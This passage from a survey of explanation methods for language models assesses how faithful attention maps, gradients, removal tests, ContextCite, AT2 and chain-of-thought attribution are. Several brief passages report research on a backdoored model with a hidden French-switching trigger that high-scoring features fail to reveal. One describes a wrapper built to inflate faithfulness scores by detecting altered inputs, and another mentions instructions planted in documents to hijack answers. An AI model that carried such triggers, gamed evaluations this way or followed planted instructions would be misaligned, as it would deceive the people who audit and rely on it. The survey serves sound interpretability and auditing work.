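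For integrated gradients and gradient × input, the result depended on how one compared the maps. The outline of a bird was still visible after several groups of layers had been randomized, because both methods multiply by the input image. But the rank correlation between the signed scores fell to zero almost as soon as the top layers were randomized. In a second check, Adebayo and colleagues trained networks on shuffled labels until the networks had memorized over 95% of the labels. They warned that an analyst could mistake the maps that these two methods produced for those networks for legitimate explanations.

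*Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) replied that the outcome of the check depends on the task. Each image given to its networks contained two objects, only one of which determined the label. On these images, guided backpropagation passed as well as plain gradients did, since its maps highlighted the relevant object and looked different from those of a random network. The original images often contained just one object, so almost any map would highlight it. Chaszczewicz concludes that a failure shows only that some combinations of method, network and task produce plausible maps without any learning, not that the method ignores the weights in general. This is still a good reason to run the check on one's own model and texts.

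The check needs adapting for attention maps. The attention weights in layer 10 don't depend on any later layer, so someone who randomizes from the output downwards will see no change until they reach layer 10. They should randomize the earlier layers instead. Still, the lack of change shows that a map of layer 10 would be the same whatever the later layers did with the information.

### A proof that some scores can be no better than guessing

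*Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) proved that the problem with the 0.5 scores extends to every method with two properties. First, the scores must add up to the difference between f at the actual input and its average at the baseline. Second, if a model just adds up separate effects of its inputs, each input must get the score it would get alone. Integrated gradients and SHAP have both properties, and people often cite such guarantees as a reason to prefer these methods.

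Suppose a user has only the saliency score and wants to know whether raising an applicant's income a little would raise or lower the model's output. By the theorem, no rule for reading the score can guarantee better results than a coin toss. With a single input, the score has to equal f(x) − f(b), whatever the curve does near x, so two models that agree at x and at the baseline b get the same score even if one is rising at x and the other is falling. For several inputs, Bilodeau and colleagues show that for any behaviour near x and any score, there is a model that has both.

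The proof applies to models flexible enough to behave one way near x and another way elsewhere, including ordinary neural networks. It doesn't apply to linear models, for which all the common methods give correct answers. It also doesn't cover plain gradients, which always succeed if the change is small enough.

Trained networks are not chosen by an adversary, so Bilodeau and colleagues trained ten networks on each of eight standard datasets and tested whether the scores predicted if the output would change, and in which direction. SHAP and integrated gradients were close to guessing in almost all the experiments. Gradients and LIME sometimes did much better on tabular data, but on images every method was close to guessing. None of the datasets contained text, and the questions were about small changes in a number, whereas a word is usually either present or absent. The theorem therefore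 doesn't carry over directly to deleted words, but the 0.5 scores show the same failure there.

Bilodeau and colleagues recommend stating the question precisely and then running the model on altered inputs until the question is answered. This takes about 20,000 runs in one of their examples with ten inputs. A question about a language model can take far fewer runs. For example, one can delete a sentence from the input and run the model once more to see whether its answer changes.

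*The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) gives a computer-checked proof of a different limit. When inputs are correlated, no ranking of all of them can be both faithful to each model and stable across equally good models. If "awful" and "dreadful" nearly always appear together, one training run may produce a model that relies on "awful" and another a model that relies on "dreadful". A ranking faithful to both models has to change between them. So a saliency method isn't necessarily faulty if its map changes after retraining.

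### Planting a shortcut

Most tests of saliency methods have no known right answer to compare against. Bastings and colleagues created one by planting a shortcut, a superficial clue that determines the label. They invented new tokens, inserted them into copies of real texts, and set each copy's label according to its token. They then trained classifiers on the original data plus these copies, which made the datasets 20% larger. On new texts with planted tokens, these classifiers were almost always right, while classifiers trained only on the original data scored 50%. The classifiers trained with the copies must therefore have been using the planted tokens, so a faithful saliency method should rank those tokens at the top.

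In the simplest version, a single planted token revealed the label. In a harder version, two planted tokens always appeared, and their order determined the label. The table shows the share of planted tokens that each method ranked at the top for short film review sentences. The LSTM is a recurrent network like those in the early attention experiments.

| Method | BERT, one token | BERT, ordered pair | LSTM, one token | LSTM, ordered pair |
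|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient length | 0.99 | 1.00 | 0.95 | 0.51 |
| Gradient × input | 0.29 | 0.31 | 1.00 | 0.92 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.71 | 0.71 | 1.00 | 0.71 |
| LIME, 3,000 altered texts | 0.98 | 0.77 | 1.00 | 0.85 |

Gradient length, which some researchers had dismissed as too simple, was almost perfect at finding the planted pairs in BERT but found only about half of them in the LSTM. Gradient × input did well on the LSTM and badly on BERT. Bastings and colleagues suspect that BERT's gradients are less noisy because the model adds each token's earlier vector back after every step.

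Details rarely reported with published heat maps made as much difference as the choice of method. Averaging the entries of BERT's gradient, instead of taking its length, lets positive and negative entries cancel, and the share of planted tokens found dropped below one half. For integrated gradients on full-length reviews with one planted token, the share found was 0.99 with the mask token as the baseline, 0.59 with zeros and 0.28 with padding. Increasing the number of steps from 100 to 1,000 rarely helped. LIME improved when it hid words in 1,000 altered texts instead of 100, but gained little from 3,000.

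LIME also usually worked better when it replaced hidden words with the unknown-word token than with the mask token. Bastings and colleagues think this is because the classifier's final training included the unknown-word token but not the mask token. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) formally defines a method as faithful only if its scores predict the effects of particular changes to the text and the model's training covered texts with such changes. Gradients fail this condition because they describe much smaller changes than people make, and methods that hide words fail it because the model was not trained on texts with hidden words.

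Bastings and colleagues did not test attention, but *Short-circuiting Shortcuts* (Eshuijs, Wang and Fokkens, 2025) examined it in GPT-2, using actors' names as the shortcut. The researchers planted one actor's name in positive reviews and another's, the "bad" actor's, in negative ones, in about 0.3% of the training data. Accuracy on positive reviews was 84% with the original names and 54% with the "bad" actor's name. One head in a late layer gave more attention to this name than to random names, and its output pushed the prediction towards "negative". A map of this head would have revealed the shortcut. But Eshuijs and colleagues found the head by replacing each head's output in turn and observing how the prediction changed, and someone with only the maps would not have known which head to look at.

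High gradient scores can also mislead in larger models with planted behaviour. *LLM Forensics* (2026) studied models with a hidden trigger that makes them switch to French. Some internal features score highly in late layers because they help to write French, but changing them doesn't control the switch. A developer who removed the highest-scoring features might leave the trigger working.

### Attention against the other methods in current models

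In the most extensive recent comparison, gradients mostly don't beat attention in language models, even though the early criticism of attention used gradients as the better measure. Jantsch and colleagues used each method to rank the tokens of a prompt, then blanked out either the highest-ranked tokens or all the others and recorded the probability of the correct next word. The scores below are the difference between the two results, averaged over different numbers of tokens. "Facts" are short statements to complete, and "questions" come with a paragraph that contains the answer.

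| Method | Llama 3.1 8B, facts | Llama 3.1 8B, questions | Mistral 7B, facts | Mistral 7B, questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random ranking | 8.6 | 1.8 | 6.7 | 0.1 |
| Average attention | 19.2 | 72.4 | 23.7 | 55.2 |
| Attention rollout | 2.5 | 28.9 | 0.7 | 28.9 |
| Gradient | 10.8 | −3.3 | 7.4 | −3.6 |
| Gradient × input | 8.7 | 29.2 | 11.9 | 4.8 |
| Integrated gradients | 14.6 | 61.6 | 28.4 | 47.3 |
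| Jantsch and colleagues' method | 28.1 | 74.8 | 36.1 | 62.9 |

Across five models from the Llama, Qwen and Mistral families, average attention beat integrated gradients in 10 of 11 combinations of model and dataset, and beat plain gradients in all 11. Rollout did worse than a random ranking in six. Jantsch and colleagues' own propagation method came first in nine, but they ran the tests to promote that method.

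These results favour attention, with some qualifications. The test blanked out only tokens of the statement, paragraph or review, so the start marker, the usual attention sink, could not distort the ranking. Cohen-Wang and colleagues found that average attention did badly on another small model, Phi-3.5-mini. Attention's advantage was also often small where the evidence was spread over many words. On film reviews, for example, average attention scored 11.5 with Llama 3.1 and integrated gradients scored 11.1.

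Propagation also looks stronger than plain gradients in another study. *Contrastive Attribution in the Wild* (2026) examined 60 cases where a language model gave a wrong answer, and altered the tokens that each method identified as the cause. Using AttnLRP and CP-LRP corrected every error, after altering an average of 1.7 and 2.0 tokens respectively, while using gradients did not correct them all.

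Huang and Chan (2026) found much smaller differences with a gentler test in *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information*. Using Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B, they blanked out tokens at random, with probabilities based on the tokens' scores, and kept the same average amount of text for every method. When the models kept the tokens with high scores, last-layer attention averaged 0.49 on one model and 0.46 on the other, integrated gradients 0.50 and 0.46, and random scores 0.43 and 0.37. When those tokens were blanked out instead, attention did slightly worse than random scores on one model and slightly better on the other. The ranking of methods can also change with the language of the text. *ICE* (2026) reports that gradients were clearly more faithful than attention for one model in French, while attention was slightly ahead for another in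 German.

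## Scoring an explanation by removing words

Suppose an attention map highlights "gorgeous" and "seductive" as the reason a model judged a film review to be positive. One can delete these two words and run the model again, or delete everything else and see whether they alone lead to the same judgement. Deleting words in this way is the most common test of faithfulness. It requires only the probability the model assigns to its answer, and it works for any kind of highlight, including one drawn by hand.

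### Comprehensiveness and sufficiency

DeYoung, Jain and colleagues (2019) defined the standard version in *ERASER*, a collection of seven datasets in which people had marked the evidence for each answer. They use two measures:

$$\text{comprehensiveness}=p(x)-p(x\setminus r),\qquad \text{sufficiency}=p(x)-p(r)$$

Here p is the probability of the model's original answer, x is the full text, r is the highlighted words alone, and x∖r is the text without them. A high comprehensiveness score is good because it means the probability fell when the highlighted words were removed. A low sufficiency score is good because it means the highlighted words alone nearly preserved the probability. The sufficiency scale is easy to misread, and some later studies reverse it.

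The two measures catch different faults. Take the earlier example of a verdict that depends on "awful" and "dreadful":

| Highlighted words | If either word is enough | If both words are necessary |
|---|---|---|
| "awful" | Comprehensiveness 0, sufficiency 0 | Comprehensiveness 1, sufficiency 1 |
| "awful" and "dreadful" | Comprehensiveness 1, sufficiency 0 | Comprehensiveness 1, sufficiency 0 |

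Highlighting only "awful" scores badly on one of the measures in each case, and highlighting both words scores well on both measures. But highlighting the whole text would also get perfect scores, so the test has to limit the length of the highlight. DeYoung and colleagues used the top 1%, 5%, 10%, 20% and 50% of tokens and averaged the results. The two measures are still standard. *Don't Go Breaking My LLM* (2026), which examines how removing attention layers from a model affects explanations, uses them with the top 10% to 50% of tokens.

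### What damaged text does to the scores

Deleting words removes information, but it also leaves a text unlike anything the model saw in training, and either could cause the probability to fall. For DeYoung and colleagues' film review classifier, deleting randomly chosen words lowered the probability by 0.058 on average, and keeping only randomly chosen words lowered it by 0.330.

Hase, Xie and Bansal (2021) give an extreme example in *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations*. Someone trains BERT to classify single words as positive or negative, then tests an explanation by replacing the word with the mask token. Every altered input is then a lone mask token, which never appeared in the training data for the task. The model's output for it therefore depends largely on the random numbers that training started from and on the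 designer's settings. The explanation's score also depends on them, which readers would not expect.

How much a model's accuracy falls depends on the method used to remove words. Hase and colleagues removed the same random words in five ways and compared the accuracy of BERT and RoBERTa, a similar encoder, after each. Accuracy fell least when they replaced the words with the mask token or blocked attention to them. Replacing the words' vectors with zeros lowered accuracy by up to 10 points more than using the mask token did.

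A poor explanation can also get a high score if the system is built to detect that words have been removed. *Goodhart's Law Applies to NLP's Explanation Benchmarks* (2023) describes a wrapper that detects whether a model has received a full text or an altered one and adjusts the output accordingly. Such a wrapper would have to be built deliberately. On reports of clinical trials, it raised the comprehensiveness of attention highlights from 0.13 to 0.61 and that of random highlights from 0.05 to 0.65, while the model's F1 score on full texts stayed at 58.2.

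Raw scores also can't be compared between models. *Normalized AOPC* (2024) shows that a model's inner workings limit how high or low any highlight can score on it. A comprehensiveness score of 0.3 might be close to the best possible on one model and mediocre on another.

### Retraining as a remedy

Hooker and colleagues proposed removing the highlighted parts from the training data, retraining the model on the rest, and measuring how much accuracy falls. After retraining, the altered inputs are no longer unfamiliar to the model. But the gaps can reveal the correct label, as Zheng, Shirani and colleagues (2024) explain in *F-Fidelity*. If a method highlights long passages in negative reviews and single words in positive ones, the retrained model can learn to classify reviews by the size of the gaps. The procedure also takes a lot of computation, because every saliency method needs its own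 retrained model.

Zheng and colleagues instead fine-tune one copy of the model on inputs with randomly chosen parts missing. During the test, they remove a random selection of the highlighted parts, never more than the copy was trained to handle. To check the test, they gradually added randomness to good explanations, so they knew the correct ranking in advance. Their test recovered this ranking better than earlier tests did. Plain removal sometimes scored completely random explanations above ones that matched the known answer.

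However, the results describe the fine-tuned copy, which may depend on different words than the model people use. Builders can avoid this problem by training the original model on incomplete texts from the start. Hase and colleagues did so by adding a copy of each training text with most of its words removed, which lowered accuracy by 0.7 points on average. *Faithfulness Measurable Masked Language Models* (2023) reports no drop on any of 16 datasets after similar training of RoBERTa.

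Scores are often worse after such training. Hase and colleagues tried many random highlights for each text and kept the one that scored best. The best comprehensiveness scores were lower for the models trained on incomplete texts on every dataset, by up to 24 points. They conclude that high scores are easier to reach when the text is unfamiliar to the model, because some subset of the words is likely to push it to an extreme output.

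Most people who have to explain a large language model's output can't retrain the model. They can compare the effect of removing the highlighted words with the effect of removing random words, which damages the text about as much. They can also replace words instead of deleting them.

### A worked example with random words

Basu and Chakraborty combined these two remedies in *ICE*, published in March 2026. In their example, a model rates the review "a gorgeous, witty, seductive movie" as positive with a score of 0.78, and attention highlights "gorgeous" and "seductive". With only those two words, the score is 0.72. With the instructions but no review, it is 0.50. The share of the signal that the highlight retains is

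$$\frac{s(\text{kept words})-s(\text{empty})}{s(\text{full text})-s(\text{empty})}=\frac{0.72-0.50}{0.78-0.50}\approx 0.79$$

This seems high, but almost any two words from such an enthusiastic review might score as well. The test therefore calculates the retention for 50 random pairs of words. The highlight scores higher than 46 of them, a win rate of 92%. A method that picked words at random would have a win rate of about 50%.

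The second version of the test replaces the words outside the highlight with words from other reviews, after a filter has excluded those that indicate a verdict. The review becomes "gorgeous a seductive an". The score is now 0.61, retention falls to 0.39 and the win rate falls to 68%, although only the removal method has changed. Replacement keeps the text at its original length, but the result is hardly more natural than "gorgeous seductive", so both versions do some damage to the text.

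The example also shows how little one short text can establish. Five words make only ten possible pairs, so about five of the 50 random draws will be the highlighted pair, which the highlight can't beat. A 92% win rate is therefore about the highest this sentence allows. Even so, four random sets did at least as well as the highlight, so the study's formula gives a p-value of (1 + 4)/(1 + 50), or about 0.10, which misses the usual 0.05 threshold for significance. Basu and Chakraborty tested attention highlights on BERT and found them significantly better than random for none of 500 short review sentences, but for 33% of 500 full-length reviews. A good average win rate supports a method in general, but each map still has to be tested individually.

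By 2026, DeYoung and colleagues had already reported average scores for random highlights, but many people still read raw scores without a random baseline. Basu and Chakraborty show how misleading this can be. They removed steps from written reasoning instead of words from a text. On one sentiment task, a Llama model with 70 billion parameters had a comprehensiveness of 0.86, but the steps being tested beat random ones only 20% of the time. The raw score and this win rate led to different verdicts in 53 of 120 such comparisons, and the raw score was more favourable in 49 of those.

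### Attention in seven language models

In the main experiment, seven language models with 1.5 to 8 billion parameters classified 500 texts in each of four English tasks: short sentences from film reviews, full film reviews, pairs of sentences where the second may or may not follow from the first, and news stories by topic. The highlight was the top 20% of tokens, ranked either by gradients or by attention averaged over all layers and heads. Basu and Chakraborty call a win rate above 60% faithful and one below 50% worse than random. The table gives the win rates for attention in percent, first with deletion and then with replacement.

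| Model | Short sentences | Full reviews | Sentence pairs | News topics |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 (1.5B) | 60.6 / 52.4 | 44.0 / 38.3 | 64.0 / 68.2 | 70.8 / 73.2 |
| LFM2 (2.6B) | 45.4 / 45.5 | 50.3 / 49.4 | 66.6 / 65.5 | 57.0 / 51.1 |
| Llama 3.2 (3B) | 53.2 / 52.7 | 71.3 / 91.8 | 86.4 / 42.6 | 56.0 / 56.9 |
| Llama 3.1 (8B) | 53.2 / 51.5 | 52.5 / 75.3 | 85.2 / 74.0 | 47.5 / 49.4 |
| Qwen 2.5 (7B) | 68.4 / 59.6 | 94.9 / 96.3 | 77.3 / 77.5 | 62.2 / 59.8 |
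| Mistral (7B) | 57.5 / 56.1 | 83.8 / 89.8 | 71.1 / 67.5 | 51.7 / 42.7 |
| DeepSeek (7B) | 62.2 / 53.9 | 84.6 / 80.5 | 63.7 / 65.5 | 49.4 / 46.7 |

With deletion, attention scored between 44.0% and 94.9%, with both extremes on full film reviews. It scored above 60% under both removal methods in 11 of the 28 combinations of model and task. Six of these were on sentence pairs, four on full reviews, one on news and none on short sentences. On the same film reviews, Qwen's attention is a good guide to the words that matter, while GPT-2's is worse than picking words at random.

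Gradients did worse than attention, which had the higher win rate in 25 of the 28 comparisons that used deletion. Of the 56 settings that used deletion, 18 were worse than random, and 14 of those used gradients. In the review above, Llama 3.1's gradients gave the highest score to the word "a". These results fit Jantsch and colleagues' finding that average attention usually beats plain gradients in current models.

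The removal methods differed most for Llama 3.2 on sentence pairs, where attention's win rate was 86.4% with deletion but 42.6% with replacement. Gradient highlights for the same model and task scored about 83% with either method, so replacement doesn't invalidate the test for every highlight. In five of the 28 attention settings, the choice of removal method determined whether the win rate reached 55%, the level that Basu and Chakraborty treat as positive evidence. On full reviews, replacement usually gave the higher win rate, probably because deleting four-fifths of a long review leaves very little coherent text.

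Other removal methods can change the result even more. In a small trial with GPT-2 on short sentences, attention won 59.8% of the time when words were deleted but 12.9% when they were replaced with the unknown-word token. The mask token suited BERT, which was trained to handle it, but models that generate text usually are not. *Probabilistic Attribution For Large Language Models* (2026) likewise warns that scores are comparable only if the removal method is the same.

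The win rate also depends on the wording of the prompt. With GPT-2, attention's win rate ranged from 43.4% to 72.7% across five prompts for the same short sentences. On sentence pairs, one prompt produced a win rate of 95.5% even though GPT-2 chose the right label only 31% of the time, about the same as guessing among three labels. A highlight can therefore be faithful to a model even when the model does the task very badly.

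These results contradict both general positions in the argument over attention. Averaged attention often identifies influential words in transformers, so it has some value, but nobody can assume that it will do so for a new model, task or prompt. Because the attention was averaged, the results don't apply to carefully chosen heads or to the learned combination of heads that Cohen-Wang and colleagues use. Anyone who repeats the test should exclude an attention sink at the start of the prompt from both the highlighted and random sets.

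The experiment also leaves out much of what people now use language models for. In every task the model produces a single label, the software cut texts off at 512 tokens, and the models are far smaller than the best ones available in late 2026. Highlighting 20% of the text is manageable for a review, but in a long legal file the highlights would cover dozens of pages.

### Agreement with human highlights

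The ERASER datasets include human highlights, so DeYoung and colleagues could measure plausibility and faithfulness on the same texts. In the table, agreement is 1 if a method gives every human-marked token a higher rank than any unmarked token.

| Highlight from | Clinical trials: agreement | Clinical trials: comprehensiveness | Film reviews: agreement | Film reviews: comprehensiveness | Sentence pairs: agreement | Sentence pairs: comprehensiveness |
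|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attention | 0.506 | −0.002 | 0.417 | 0.129 | 0.395 | 0.105 |
| Gradients | 0.016 | 0.046 | 0.385 | 0.142 | 0.416 | 0.180 |
| LIME | 0.014 | 0.006 | 0.280 | 0.187 | 0.513 | 0.437 |
| Random scores | 0.014 | −0.001 | 0.259 | 0.058 | 0.357 | 0.081 |

An explanation's agreement with people does not show whether it is faithful to the model. On the clinical trials, attention agreed with the medical experts who marked the evidence far better than any other method did, but deleting the words it highlighted had no more effect than deleting random ones. That classifier was poor, with an F1 score of 0.429, so it may have made little use of the evidence its attention highlighted. The film review classifier scored 0.970, and there the ranking of the three methods by agreement with people is the exact reverse of their ranking by the effect of deleting words. On sentence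 pairs, the two rankings match, and LIME comes first in both.

Basu and Chakraborty found the same for individual texts. They tested GPT-2, DeepSeek and Mistral on sentence pairs and measured the correlation between each highlight's win rate and its overlap with the human highlight. All the correlations were between −0.02 and 0.04. With about 400 texts per model, they could easily have missed a correlation below 0.14, but one that weak would be of no practical use.

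### Larger models and known answers

Huang and Chan also ran their test with randomly blanked tokens on a larger model, Llama 3.1 70B. When the test mostly kept the high-scoring tokens, last-layer attention got 0.62 and random scores got 0.51. When it mostly blanked them, the results were 0.42 for attention and 0.38 for random scores. They also tested text the models had written themselves, which consisted of answers to questions about stories and continuations of Wikipedia biographies. On this text, attention beat random scores on both measures in the 70B model and two smaller ones.

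Their study also shows why a random baseline must keep as many words as the highlight it is compared with. An earlier version of the test kept more of the text for methods whose scores were higher on average. It kept about 80 words of a film review for random scores and 17 for attention, so random scores got the better result, 0.132 against 0.052. Even when the amount of text was equal, the methods beat random scores on the smaller models only if more than half of the text remained. This only weakly supports the usual display, in which a few dark words represent the whole explanation.

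*The Attribution Contract for Generative Language Models* (2026) reports a more favourable result for single next tokens. Its saliency ranking beat random rankings for 91% of the tokens when the test removed positions and for 78% when it added them back. Integrated gradients scores should add up to the change in output, but how closely they did so correlated only weakly with how well the ranking performed (−0.26 and −0.22).

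A method can also do well on removal tests but fail tests where the correct explanation is known. Sun, Atanasova and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Evaluation Framework for Highlight Explanations of Context Utilisation in Language Models*. They gave five models, each with up to 7 billion parameters, passages that contradicted what the models had learned in training. One passage placed the headquarters of the Welsh football club Newport County in Ankara. A model that answers "Ankara" must have used the passage, while one that answers "Newport" relied on memory. A good explanation should let a reader tell these cases apart without seeing the answer.

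For a head in the last layer, the attention scores of its five highest-ranked tokens removed only about 9% of the uncertainty about which source the model had used. Integrated gradients did no better, although both methods had scored well on removal tests. Leave-one-out scores removed about 20%, but their performance varied widely between models and datasets. Sun and colleagues also tested a head chosen from any layer because it favoured the model's answer over the alternative. This head removed about 17%, and with two competing passages it did best, removing about 25%. All the methods got worse as the passages grew longer. Both attention methods also tended to favour the first of two long passages, even when the answer came from the second.

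*Surrogate Fidelity* (2026) adds evidence against using an open model's attention map to explain a closed model. Attention scores agreed strongly between models, but the effects of removing words, though similar in size, often differed in direction. Two models can attend to the same word even when it supports the answer in one and counts against it in the other.

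## Explaining a long generated answer

Most of these tests involve explaining a single label or the next word. A language model that reviews a loan application is more likely to write several paragraphs, perhaps after pages of reasoning and a few searches of the bank's records. It predicts each token separately, so its answer is the result of hundreds of predictions. Whoever explains the answer must choose which predictions to explain, and the later ones depend partly on text the model has already written.

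### Choosing what to explain

The usual target for a passage is the log-probability of its tokens:

$$F=\sum_{t\in T}\log p(y_t\mid x,\,y_{<t})$$

Here x is the prompt, y_t is the token at position t, and y_{<t} is the sequence of tokens generated before it. T is the set of positions to explain, which can cover one word, one sentence or the whole answer.

A removal method calculates F, deletes part of the prompt, and calculates F again for the same answer, without having the model write a new one. The change in F measures how much less likely that exact wording became. The model might still have reached the same conclusion in other words without the deleted part. The score can also depend more on wording than on the conclusion. Deleting the instruction "reply in formal English" may lower the log-probability of a refusal letter more than deleting the applicant's income does, because the instruction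 affects nearly every word and the income perhaps only one.

Contrastive explanation avoids much of this by explaining why the model wrote one thing and not another. Yin and Neubig (2022), in *Interpreting Language Models with Contrastive Explanations*, use the prompt "Can you stop the dog from", which GPT-2 continues with "barking". They found that ordinary saliency scores such as gradient × input usually highlight the token just before the prediction, here "from". The invented logits below show how a contrast changes this. Each score is the fall in the logit of "barking", or in its lead over the alternative, when one word is removed.

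| Missing word | Logit of "barking" | Logit of "crying" | Logit of "walking" | Score for "barking" | Score for "barking", not "crying" | Score for "barking", not "walking" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 9.0 | 7.0 | 6.5 | | | |
| "from" | 3.0 | 1.2 | 0.6 | 6.0 | 0.2 | 0.1 |
| "dog" | 6.0 | 7.5 | 6.0 | 3.0 | 3.5 | 2.5 |
| "stop" | 8.0 | 6.2 | 7.5 | 1.0 | 0.2 | 2.0 |

"From" has the highest ordinary score because all three continuations need it, but it has little effect on the choice among them. "Dog" explains why the model wrote "barking" rather than "crying", and "stop" also helps to explain why it did not write "walking".

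The same subtraction works for sentences. If one compares "The loan is refused" with "The loan is approved", the log-probabilities of the shared opening words cancel out, and so does most of the influence of the instruction about formal English. The user has to supply the alternative, and this choice can change the explanation.

### Removing parts of the prompt

For a long prompt, sentences are usually more convenient units than tokens. Cohen-Wang, Shah and colleagues (2024), in *ContextCite*, developed a method that scores each sentence of the supplied documents by its effect on a statement in the answer. It makes 32 altered copies of the documents, keeping or deleting each sentence with equal probability, and records the probability p of the original statement for each copy. It then fits a linear model:

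$$\log\frac{p}{1-p}\approx b+\sum_i w_i v_i$$

For each copy, v_i is 1 if sentence i is present and 0 if it is missing. The fitted w_i is the sentence's score, and b is a constant. The left side is the statement's log-odds rather than its probability because log-odds, like the sum, can take any value. The procedure is close to LIME but weights all altered copies equally. Both methods penalize non-zero scores during fitting, so most sentences score exactly zero.

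With this penalty, a few runs are enough to score many sentences. The number of runs needed grows in proportion to the number of sentences that matter, but only with the logarithm of the total number. In one example, Llama-3-8B answered a question about the weather in Antarctica from a text of 98 sentences, and two of those sentences accounted for most of the effect. Deleting both changed the log-odds by about the sum of the changes from deleting each one alone, which is consistent with the linear model.

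The team tested ContextCite on news summaries and two question-answering datasets. With 32 runs, its scores matched or beat those from leave-one-out, gradients and average attention on Llama-3-8B and Phi-3-mini, and a smaller test on Llama-3-70B was also favourable. Average attention came close to ContextCite on Llama-3-8B but did badly on Phi-3-mini. When the team planted instructions in the documents to hijack the answer, ContextCite ranked the planted text first more than 95% of the time. It predicted the effects of deletions less well when it scored individual words.

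The method takes about 32 times as much compute as generating the answer. The runs can take place in parallel, and one set is enough to explain every sentence of the answer.

A high score means that a sentence led to the statement, not that it supports it. If the model misreads a sentence about last year's income, that sentence should still score highly, and a reader who looks it up will find the mistake. Cohen-Wang and colleagues had Llama-3-8B check its own answers, and it separated correct answers from incorrect ones better when given only the top-scoring sentences than when given the full documents. A sentence that fully supports the statement can score near zero if the model had already learned the fact in training.

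Deleting a sentence can also change the meaning of the sentences around it. In "John lives in Boston. Charlie lives in New York. He sometimes visits San Francisco", deleting the second sentence makes "he" refer to John. *Probabilistic Attribution For Large Language Models* describes an alternative for single tokens, which keeps the token's position but doesn't specify which token fills it. This preserves the prompt's length but does not solve the problem of pronouns.

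### Repeated information in long documents

An annual report may state the same figure in its summary, a table and an appendix. Deleting any one of these passages then has no effect, and random deletion only partly solves the problem. Suppose that the model states the figure if at least one of the sentences containing it is present, and that the output is 1 if it does and 0 if it doesn't. Each sentence would then get these scores:

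| Sentences with the figure | Leave-one-out score | Score from a linear fit with unlimited runs | Average number of runs, out of 32, in which all are missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 16 |
| 2 | 0 | 0.5 | 8 |
| 3 | 0 | 0.25 | 4 |
| 5 | 0 | 0.06 | 1 |
| 10 | 0 | 0.002 | 0.03 |

Each further copy halves the scores of the others. With ten copies, there is a 97% chance that every one of the 32 runs contains at least one of them, in which case the linear model has no data on what happens without them. Cohen-Wang and colleagues acknowledge that repeated information can defeat their method. They advise users to set aside a few random deletions and check whether the scores predict their effects. This is a good general check, but it would miss the ten copies because the extra deletions would almost always leave at least one in place. It is better to search the document for every passage that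 states the figure and delete them all at once, which takes only one more run.

### When attention weights become evidence

ContextCite's 32 runs explain only one answer. AT2 (Cohen-Wang and colleagues, 2025) uses similar runs to learn a coefficient for each attention head, and can then apply those coefficients to new answers.

Suppose head A gives two sentences weights of 0.60 and 0.10, while head B gives them 0.05 and 0.30. An averaged map would shade the first sentence darker (0.325 against 0.20). But if deletions in many other texts had shown that a sentence's effect follows head B's weight and is unrelated to head A's, AT2 would learn a coefficient of 0 for A and, say, 4 for B, giving the sentences scores of 0.2 and 1.2.

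This calibration makes attention weights useful as evidence, because without it nobody knows how a weight of 0.30 relates to the output. Calibrated weights can be used to predict which deletions would lower the probability of the answer most, and anyone who can run the model can test that prediction.

Coefficients learned from general instruction-following examples worked about as well as those learned from the task in question, and coefficients learned for tokens also worked for sentences. In HotpotQA, a dataset in which each question requires facts from two passages mixed in with several irrelevant ones, the researchers kept only the passages that AT2 ranked highest and had the models answer again. Across 4,000 questions, this improved the answers more than choosing passages by using 32 deletions per question.

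Learning AT2's coefficients takes as many runs as explaining 2,000 answers with ContextCite. AT2 therefore makes sense for a bank that explains thousands of answers from one model, but not for someone who wants to explain a single disputed letter.

AT2 has limits that calibration can't remove. It adds up separate effects, so it can't represent two sentences that matter only in combination. It also can't answer a contrastive question, because the attention weights are the same whichever word the model then writes. Like ContextCite, AT2 learns from random deletions, so it probably undervalues repeated information too. The researchers judged it by how well it predicts the effects of deletions, which is what they had trained it to do.

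### Reasoning before the answer

A model given a document that states a man's year of birth might answer, "He was born in 1990. He is 34 years old." ContextCite would probably trace the first sentence to the document but might find no source for the second. The model can work out the age from the first sentence of its answer, which stays in place while ContextCite deletes parts of the document.

Reasoning models may write thousands of tokens before they answer, and much of the prompt's influence on the answer can pass through those tokens. In Xue and colleagues' letter-counting task, for example, the model based its answer partly on counts it had already written. *Tracing the Evidence* (2026), which studies models that take in images and text, accounts for both this indirect influence and the prompt's direct influence. It scores how much each token contributes to every later one, then follows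 those contributions forward to the answer.

Wei, Belkhiter and colleagues (2026), in *Local Causal Attribution of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, work with whole steps of reasoning. Their method, AttriCoT, deletes one sentence of the prompt or one step of the output at a time and measures the change in log-probability of every later step. They average over the tokens in each step so that long steps don't dominate, then fit a linear model to the changes. For a prompt of 10 sentences and an output of 40 steps, 50 runs yield scores for all 1,180 pairs of an earlier and a later part.

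Wei and colleagues tested the scores by deleting the highest-ranked parts, up to 20% of them, and adding up the resulting falls in log-probability. The table shows results for school mathematics problems; higher numbers are better. Thought Anchors is an earlier method that also hides one sentence at a time. "DS" marks models trained on the output of a larger DeepSeek model.

| Method | DS-Llama-8B | DS-Qwen-14B | DS-Qwen3-8B | Qwen3-8B |
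|---|---|---|---|---|
| AttriCoT | 231 | 217 | 139 | 167 |
| Thought Anchors, better version | 196 | 182 | 123 | 161 |
| Asking GPT-OSS-120B to rank the steps | 136 | 143 | 62 | 72 |
| Removing attention in one layer | 107 | 87 | 66 | 58 |

The attention method set the attention weights on a step to zero in one layer and estimated the effect with a shortened version of the rest of the network. It needed much less computation than AttriCoT but scored less than half as well on every model, even at the best layer the researchers found. Training the shortened network helped on only one of the four models. These results aren't evidence against AT2, which combines all layers and heads. The test also favours AttriCoT, whose scores come from the same kind of deletion that the test uses.

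AttriCoT keeps the later steps as the model wrote them. If step 20 repeats a figure from step 3, deleting step 3 may barely affect the answer, even if the model would never have written step 20 without step 3. Testing for this would require deleting step 3 and letting the model continue from there many times, which Wei and colleagues note takes much more computation.

*DeltaTrace* (Liang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) explains the reasoning and the answer together. It calculates F for the complete response, replaces all the prompt tokens being explained with an end-of-text marker, and calculates F again. One backward pass then divides the difference among those tokens. Tokens get positive scores if they made the response more likely and negative scores if they made it less likely.

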